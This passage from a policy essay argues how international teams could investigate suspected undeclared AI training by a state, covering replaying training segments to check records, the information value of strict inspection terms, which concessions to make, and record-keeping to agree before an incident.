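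Rerunning part of the training would test whether the declared records are genuine. The team would choose a stretch of the run at random, load the model saved at the start of that stretch and repeat the steps. The result should closely match the next saved version, apart from small differences caused by how chips round numbers. A host could fake a whole run that passes this test, but doing so would take a lot of computing, which would show up in the electricity figures.

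If everything matches, the team could report that it found no undeclared training at this centre between these dates, but not that the state has no secret programme, because there might be a second centre. Tracking chip sales would reduce that doubt without removing it, since chips can pass through several countries and older ones may be missing from the records.

### The objection that strict terms mean no visit

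A government that denies having a programme may simply refuse all this. WHO's defenders made the same point about its terms with China.

But a weaker visit may yield much less information. With the earlier illustrative figures and a suspicion of 10 per cent beforehand, an independent audit yields about 29 times as much information on average as a guided tour (0.14 bits against 0.005). If strict terms reduced the chance of a visit from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, insisting on them would still yield nearly ten times as much information on average.

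This comparison leaves out other benefits of a visit. Foreign engineers might help to stop an accident that is still spreading, and their governments would be foolish to keep them at home over a dispute about interviews. Governments should send help immediately on whatever terms the host accepts, and negotiate the inquiry separately. Helpers sent on those terms should not publish a verdict on the cause. The first WHO mission to China did so when it attributed the outbreak to an animal source.

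Some strict terms also place little burden on an honest host. A list of refusals, a hash or a dissenting opinion reveals no trade secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted a similar term by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which included a statement on whether any undisclosed redactions had affected its conclusions. These companies chose to cooperate and gain from appearing responsible, so their example may not persuade a government with a secret programme, but it does make it harder to argue that such a term is unworkable.

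If negotiators have to make concessions, they should start with those that weaken the inquiry least. They can accept escorts, a later arrival once the records are safe, a ban on taking data away, and the host striking a few more names from the list of experts. They should be very reluctant to give up private interviews and complete transcripts, and if they do, they should report a narrower conclusion. A team that cannot publish the host's refusals or disagree with the host should not call its work an inquiry, though it could still go and describe the trip as a technical visit.

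I expect a host suspected of running an AI programme to refuse inspections unless it had agreed to them before anyone accused it. States are more willing to accept a rule when they don't know whether they will be the accuser or the accused. The rule also has to apply to the countries that want it most. The United States and Germany withheld their evidence on COVID-19 from SAGO, and a government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its own AI companies will have trouble demanding that other countries let inspectors in.

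Governments and developers should therefore settle these points before an incident:

- how long developers keep transcripts, saved models and chip-use records, and who receives the hashes
- which events start an inquiry, so that nobody has to vote on a particular country
- a list of vetted investigators, with security clearances and funding already in place
- secure rooms where they can run models without removing them
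- protection for staff who talk to them
- the rights to dissent, to publish without the host's consent and to list refusals

The dates, sites and names of witnesses can be settled only after an incident. Record-keeping is the most urgent item, because negotiation cannot recover deleted logs. It is also the easiest to start, since California, New York, Illinois or the EU could require their own developers to keep records without waiting for the Manchester Compact.
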